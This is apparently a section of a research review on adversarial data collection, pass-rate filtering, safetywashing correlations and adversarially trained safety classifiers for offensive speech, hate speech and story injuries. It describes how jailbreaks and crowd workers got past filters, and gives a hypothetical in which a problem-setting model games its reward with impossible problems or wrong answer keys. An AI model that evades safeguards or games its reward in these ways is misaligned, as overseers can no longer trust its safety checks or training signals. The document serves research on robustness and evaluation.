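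Choosing problems by pass rate leaves out what a model already handles well, just as few of the questions that fooled BERT were about dates. A model that stops practising those skills may get worse at them, and mixing in some easier problems is an easy way to reduce that risk. Researchers should therefore measure a filter's benefit by comparing models trained with and without it, using the same total compute, on tests unrelated to the pool of training problems. A faster rise in reward during training shows only that the model is learning that pool more quickly.

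Meta removed easy data when it trained Llama 4, which looks like adversarial filtering on a larger scale. But the argument for middling pass rates follows from how the training step is calculated, not from the literature on adversarial filtering. The nearest older ideas are active learning, in which people label the examples a model is least certain about, and curriculum learning, which orders examples from easy to hard. Unlike AFLite, a pass-rate filter does not look for shortcuts. It removes problems that need a skill the model already has or is too far from having.

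### Models that set problems for models

R-Zero and Absolute Zero have models both write and solve the problems, without human involvement. In designs of this kind, a setter proposes a problem, a solver makes several attempts, and the solver trains on the results. The solver's pass rate determines the setter's reward, so the setter learns to write problems of the desired difficulty. This resembles dynamic adversarial data collection, with a model in place of the crowd workers.

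If the setter's reward rose with the solver's failure rate, the setter would do best by writing impossible problems or supplying wrong answer keys. The crowd workers who wrote Adversarial NLI had a similar incentive, but other people checked their successes. A reward equal to the chance that the solver's attempts disagree avoids the worst of this, because an impossible problem earns nothing. However, a question that the solver can only answer by guessing between two answers still earns almost the maximum.

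If people don't write the answer key, it has to come from somewhere else. For problems about computer code, running the code gives a reliable key, but this limits the subjects that can be covered. The solver's most common answer can also serve as the key, but this works well only for easy problems, not for the harder ones that are most useful for training. Suppose the solver makes nine attempts and its wrong attempts all give the same answer. The majority is right 99.9% of the time if each attempt has a 90% chance of being right, but only 73% of the time if that chance is 60%, and half the time if it is 50%. Below 50%, the mistake usually becomes the key, and the solver is rewarded for making it. The most common answer is more reliable when the wrong answers vary, so the risk is greatest where a model consistently makes the same mistake.

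## Whether this work counts as safety or capability research

AI safety researchers usually count robustness as part of their field, because a model that people can easily fool makes a poor safeguard. On that view, datasets such as Adversarial NLI (ANLI) belong to safety research. But harder tests also give developers a target, and training on a model's errors may simply make it better in general.

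### Stated aims and later uses

Nie and colleagues said their primary aim for ANLI was to create a large NLI benchmark that the best models of the day would fail. They offered their method as a remedy for benchmarks that go out of date quickly and models that break when people probe them. Their introduction opens with the claim that challenging benchmarks have helped drive progress in AI. They also compare the writer of an example to a "white hat" hacker, who looks for weaknesses so that the owner can fix them.

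Zellers and colleagues presented HellaSwag as a case study for "verified progress in NLP", in which researchers would repeatedly build and break datasets so that benchmarks and models evolved together. Making tests harder was therefore one purpose of this work from the start. Neither paper's introduction gives preventing harm from AI systems as a goal.

Later work mostly used the datasets to build and compare capable models, for instance in FLAN's instruction tuning and in experiments on choosing pretraining data. Safety researchers have also used them to measure capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) calculates a model's general capability from twelve tests, including HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

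People who build a benchmark have little control over such uses and may not know about them. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports interviews with developers of AI safety benchmarks. They hoped their tests would measure progress, allow comparisons between models and help hold companies accountable, but they often got no feedback and were unsure whether anyone was using the tests.

### Capabilities externalities

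*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) makes the main argument for judging safety work by its effect on capability. It lists robustness as one of four areas of safety research, alongside monitoring, alignment and the safety of the wider system around a model. It uses "general capabilities" to mean things like accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems.

Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that intelligence can help or harm safety. A more intelligent model avoids more accidents, but it can also do more damage if someone directs it maliciously or loses control of it. Suppose a researcher tries to improve model A's score on a safety test. Model B scores higher than A and has the same general capabilities. Model C scores higher than A because it is more capable overall. B is clearly safer than A, but C may not be, because its extra capability has mixed effects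 on safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the increase in C's capability a capabilities externality. They recommend that safety researchers measure a method's effect on both a safety test and a test of general capability, and try to improve the balance between the two.

Some researchers argue that they need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems don't require this, and that the rest of the field will advance capabilities anyway. The second reply weakens their own case a little, because if so many others are already advancing capabilities, a single dataset that helps them adds little to the total risk. The remaining objection is that the people who built the dataset could have worked on a problem that nobody else would solve.

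Training on ANLI looks more like model B than model C by their two-part test. It made RoBERTa much better on the ANLI test and hardly changed its scores on ordinary NLI tests. But those ordinary tests cover only one task, so they are weak evidence of any effect on general capability.

The test also misses the effect that HellaSwag and ANLI were meant to have. It compares one model before and after a change in training, whereas a benchmark works by changing what other people build. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend creating safety benchmarks because good ones "spur large community research efforts". A general language benchmark could spur capabilities research in the same way, and retraining one model would not reveal that effect.

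### Measuring what a safety test has in common with capability

Ren and colleagues compared many models instead of retraining one. They wanted to know which safety tests a developer could improve on simply by building a bigger model. If a company then advertised the higher score as progress on safety, they would call it safetywashing. Their method has three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability tests. These include HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the knowledge test MMLU, school mathematics problems and medical exam questions. They rescaled each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
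2. They found the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the twelve scores that varies most from model to model. Each model's value on it is its capabilities score. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, the smaller Llama-3 8B scored 1.10, and Qwen-1.5 with half a billion parameters scored −7.56. This one number captured 70.8% of the variance in the twelve tests.
3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by score on a safety test, arranged so that higher means safer, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two. They call the result the capabilities correlation.

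Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's capability rank and its safety rank. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a safety test, four of them differ by one rank, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Identical rankings would give 100% and reversed rankings −100%.

Ren and colleagues also correlated the safety scores with estimated training compute for the 21 models where they could estimate it. The table shows their robustness results in per cent. For the two image tests, ImageNet accuracy replaces the capabilities score.

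| Test | What it contains | Correlation with capability | With training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Hypotheses that people wrote to fool BERT and RoBERTa | 81.5 | 86.1 |
| AdvGLUE | Altered questions from GLUE, tuned against BERT and RoBERTa | 65.5 | 69.2 |
| AdvGLUE++ | Altered GLUE questions, tuned against newer models | 45.8 | 48.5 |
| Jailbreaks by people | Harmful requests in prompts that people wrote to get past refusals | −31.4 | −15.2 |
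| Jailbreaks by a language model | The same, with prompts that a model refined | −42.8 | −22.5 |
| Jailbreaks by automated search | The same, with text that an algorithm found | −28.4 | −9.2 |
| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong | 97.9 | – |
| Attacks on ImageNet images | Tiny changes calculated to mislead a classifier | −41.8 | – |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. The negative figures mean the more capable models in this group tended to resist fewer jailbreaks.

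Ren and colleagues cite the 81.5% correlation between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, as an example of a high correlation. The average correlation between their capability tests was 67.5%, and they treat anything below 40% as low. They conclude that ANLI and ImageNet-A are now hard to distinguish from general tests of performance, while the jailbreak sets measure something else.

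Comparing AdvGLUE with GLUE, its source, suggests that much of AdvGLUE measures ordinary language ability. The unaltered GLUE questions had a capabilities correlation of 61.7%, slightly below AdvGLUE's 65.5%, so making the questions adversarial hardly changed how the models ranked. Ren and colleagues extend this conclusion to AdvGLUE++, although its correlation is 16 points lower. The same comparison for ANLI would require the same models' scores on ordinary NLI data.

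### How far the correlations support the conclusion

Including HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which were adversarially filtered, in the capabilities score must have little effect on the numbers, although it makes judging an adversarial dataset against that score look circular. If every pair of the twelve tests had the average correlation of 67.5% and all had equal weight, a score without those two would have a correlation of more than 99% with the original. Under the same assumptions, a typical capability test would have a correlation of about 80% with a score calculated from the other eleven. ANLI's 81.5% is close to that, which is stronger evidence that ANLI behaves like a capability test than the comparison with the SAT is.

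The sample has only 26 models, so the correlations are imprecise. Rough 95% intervals run from 63% to 91% for ANLI, from 9% to 72% for AdvGLUE++, and from −63% to 8% for human-written jailbreaks. The interval for the automated search also includes zero. These intervals are probably too narrow, because several of the models come from the same developer and aren't independent. The gap between ANLI and the jailbreaks is too large to be chance, but the claim that capable models are easier to jailbreak is much less certain.

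The correlation also depends on the range of models tested. Models ranging from half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of 2024 will rank in much the same order on most tests of language understanding. The correlation could be far lower among models of similar strength, which is the comparison that matters to someone choosing between them.

ANLI's adversaries, BERT and RoBERTa, were also several years older than the chat models. The dataset would probably have given a different result when it was new, since every version of GPT-3 except the largest scored at chance on it, although some were much more capable than others. Ren and colleagues allow that ANLI and ImageNet-A may have captured something distinct in earlier models. Their figure describes what a fixed set of old adversarial examples measures now, and it doesn't settle what adversarial data collection (ADC) measures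 in general. If people attacked each model afresh, as crowd workers did when Bartolo and colleagues asked them to fool four question-answering models, the same models might rank quite differently.

Ren and colleagues suggest that static adversarial tests are more open to safetywashing than attacks that adapt to each model. The table supports this for images, where the calculated changes were tuned to a model and ImageNet-A was a fixed collection. The support is weaker for language, because the three jailbreak sets were also fixed attacks carried over from other models. A simpler difference is that an ANLI question has a right answer that takes skill to find, whereas a model passes a jailbreak test by refusing. A weak model can refuse, and it may also pass because it lacks the skill to carry out the harmful request.

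The correlation also doesn't show what causes what. Training data is one likely link, since instruction-tuning collections such as FLAN's included ANLI and some developers of strong chat models may have trained on it. More capable models may also be better at handling ANLI's long passages and numerical reasoning. This seems the more important reason, because FLAN did well on ANLI even when trained without any NLI data. Neither explanation implies that building ANLI made models more capable.

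A test that tracks capability across models can still be useful for other comparisons. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated probabilities match the outcomes. Across models it mostly tracks accuracy, with a correlation of 95.5%, but it can isolate the effect of a calibration method on a single model. ANLI could likewise show whether a training method makes a particular model harder to fool. Ren and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that people will keep to such comparisons. They point out that Google DeepMind reported one part of a social bias test as a safety result, although the test's creators had included that part only as a check on question answering.

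### The dispute over robustness

Ren and colleagues list arguments on both sides but call them all dubious, because they think only measurement can settle whether robustness is safety or capability research. One argument for treating it as safety work is that it concerns rare cases and leaves average performance alone, just as becoming more resistant to poison doesn't make a person more intelligent. Another is that the problem will not go away by itself, because attackers improve along with defenders. A third is that future AI agents may take guidance from a model of human values, and if that model has weak points, an agent could exploit them and pursue something people don't want.

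On the other hand, a model that handles more difficult situations is a better model. Self-driving cars, for instance, remain rare because they are not robust enough, so robustness is part of their capability. Some people also expect a sufficiently intelligent system to stop falling for trivial tricks without any special effort.

The measurements partly support both sides. The ANLI result fits the view that scale fixes such errors, and the jailbreak results fit the view that some weaknesses persist. The poison analogy seems to describe the earlier training experiments well, since models trained on adversarial data became harder to fool but not better at ordinary tests. They sometimes became worse at those tests, which the analogy does not capture.

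Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on problems that larger models will not solve, and to report the capabilities correlation of every new safety test. This is sensible advice about priorities, but it is hard to predict which problems scaling will not solve. In 2020, scale seemed to make little difference on ANLI, so researchers following the advice could reasonably have chosen to work on it.

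Recent work also covers agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are more vulnerable to adversaries or misbehave more on their own, which is consistent with the direction of the jailbreak correlations. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) measured the correlation between completing few harmful tasks and correctly recognising harmless records of an agent's activity. It was near zero across the full set of models but unstable in small sets, which is another reason to be careful with correlations from a couple of dozen models. The paper also cites a check of twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks that found little agreement between the benchmarks. If safety tests don't agree with one another, a low correlation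 with capability may mean only that a test is noisy. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation is not evidence of a test's quality.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that a safety test differs from an ordinary one because it measures how much harm a system could do. By that standard, GPT-5 could score worse than GPT-2, since only GPT-5 is capable enough to produce something like a weapon design. ANLI's labels record only whether an inference is correct, and a wrong answer about a Wikipedia passage harms nobody by itself.

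A similar question applies to Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety co-organised. Nine of the twelve people who wrote *Safetywashing* worked there. The exam tests expert knowledge with questions selected because current models got them wrong, so it is a capability benchmark, and developers could treat it as a target. Its defenders could use the distinction *Safetywashing* makes between a benchmark's effect on competition among developers and the information it gives policymakers about what models can do. Whether that information justifies the competition depends on how people use the scores.

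### Classifiers for offensive messages

Some researchers have used ADC to build safeguards directly. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, trained a classifier to detect offensive messages in conversation. They started with a BERT model trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, then had crowd workers submit messages that the workers considered offensive but the model would label safe.

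After 1,000 successful messages, Dinan and colleagues trained a new model on them and started another round. From the second round, a message had to fool both the original model and the latest one. For comparison, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages with no model to beat. The researchers added nine harmless messages for each offensive one. The table shows the F1 for detecting offensive messages, after three rounds or the equivalent amount of ordinary data:

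| Test messages | Original model | Trained on ordinary messages too | Trained on adversarial messages too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Written without a model | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Written to fool a model, all rounds | 0.0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |
| Written to fool a model, third round | 0.0 | 13.7 | 59.9 |

The original model scores zero on the adversarial messages because they are the ones workers used to fool it. The comparison also favours the adversarially trained model, because its training and test messages were collected by the same process and the model trained on ordinary data shares much of its training with the original.

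The new attacks in each round are better evidence. Workers got 74.3% of their messages past the original model. In the second round, 31.1% got past both models in use, and in the third, 18.3%. Requiring workers to fool two models hardly affected the later rates, since less than 1% of messages in each round fooled the newer model but not the original. Dinan and colleagues did not have workers attack the model trained on ordinary messages, so it is unclear how much of the decline was due to training on adversarially written ones.

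The gain came with a serious drawback for websites that remove flagged comments. On Wikipedia comments, about 29% of the messages that the final adversarial model flagged were not offensive, compared with about 15% for the original model.

The workers' messages changed as the models improved. By the third round, only 1.2% contained common obscenities, compared with 18.2% of messages written without a model to fool, and more of them used negation. When the researchers then let workers reply within a conversation, fooling the model became easier again. For instance, after one speaker says that they love to read, the reply "reading the menu doesnt count" is an insult, though it is not offensive on its own. The workers' average score rose from 1.6 to 2.89 out of five. The paper also reports that 76.8% of these replies got past both models, which would imply an average of about 4.7, so one figure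 must be wrong or measure something else. By either figure, a model that had become robust to single messages was still easy to fool in a setting it had not been trained for.

### Hate speech

*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) describes the hate speech data that became one of Dynabench's first four tasks. Twenty trained annotators wrote the entries over four rounds. The share of entries that fooled the model fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three.

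The lack of progress in the last round doesn't necessarily mean that the model had stopped improving, because the annotators were becoming more skilled and, from the third round, based their entries on real hateful posts. They also agreed less about the labels. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, fell from 0.815 in the second round to 0.55 and then 0.52. Some of the later errors may therefore be disagreements about what counts as hate.

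The results also suggest that guidance and label-flipping edits helped at least as much as having annotators try to fool a live model. Vidgen and colleagues trained models on single rounds and tested them on data from the final round. The original model, trained on older datasets, had an F1 of 60.9. A model trained only on the first round, in which annotators just tried to trick the classifier, had 52.4. One trained only on the second round, with about 8,000 entries, had 74.9. In that round, annotators received a list of weaknesses known from earlier research and began making label-flipping edits, which they wrote without seeing a model's answers. The final test data also contain such edits, so part of the advantage may come from the shared format.

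The classifier's accuracy on the HateCheck diagnostic tests rose from 60% to about 95%. After the first round, the model recognised 91% of the hateful items but only 67% of the harmless ones, and its score on the harmless items was worse than before. The final model got 95% and 93%, while Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, got 90% and 48%. Vidgen and colleagues warn that HateCheck may not be fully independent, because its tests overlap with the list of known weaknesses. They found 21 entries that match HateCheck items apart from capitals and punctuation. These are too few to explain the result, but similar wording could have helped more than exact copies did.

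They also argue that adversarial writing resembles the conditions a hate speech classifier works in, since people who post hateful content look for ways around it. This justification is stronger than the one for ANLI, because few people have a reason to mislead a model about whether one sentence follows from another.

### High-stakes reliability

Redwood Research used adversarial training to prepare for future systems in which a single failure could be catastrophic. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) chose story writing as a harmless stand-in. A language model continues a three-sentence story excerpt, and a classifier must reject any continuation in which a character is injured.

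The researchers trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled examples, mostly from fan fiction, and attacked it in three ways. Contractors wrote examples by hand that it wrongly accepted, GPT-3 paraphrased those examples, and contractors then rewrote examples with a tool that suggested changes. After each attack, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the data so far. They removed one ordinary example for each adversarial one they added, so every classifier trained on the same number of examples. By the end, about 11% of the training examples were adversarial.

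Without the tool, contractors took an average of 20 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 44 minutes in the final one. With the tool, the average rose from 13 minutes to 26. The remaining failures were also less extreme, with fewer direct descriptions of injury. Contractors attacked a randomly assigned classifier each day without knowing which it was, so differences in their skill are unlikely to explain the main result.

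Performance on ordinary stories did not change. Both the original and the final classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries and wrongly rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. People rated filtered stories as no worse than unfiltered ones. The final classifier resembles Hendrycks and Mazeika's model B, since it became harder to attack without becoming better at its ordinary job. A filter for injuries in stories would also do little to help someone build a more capable general model.

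The ordinary test could hardly have shown an improvement, though, because the original classifier already missed fewer than one injury in a thousand. Ziegler and colleagues could therefore measure progress only through attacks, and those gains were largest where the attacks resembled the training data. Hendrycks and Mazeika regard making attacks harder as a worthwhile aim in itself, and doubling the time an attack takes achieves that. Ziegler and colleagues, however, aimed to avoid even a single catastrophic failure, and the result falls far short of that because an attacker with half an hour and a good tool could still expect to find one.
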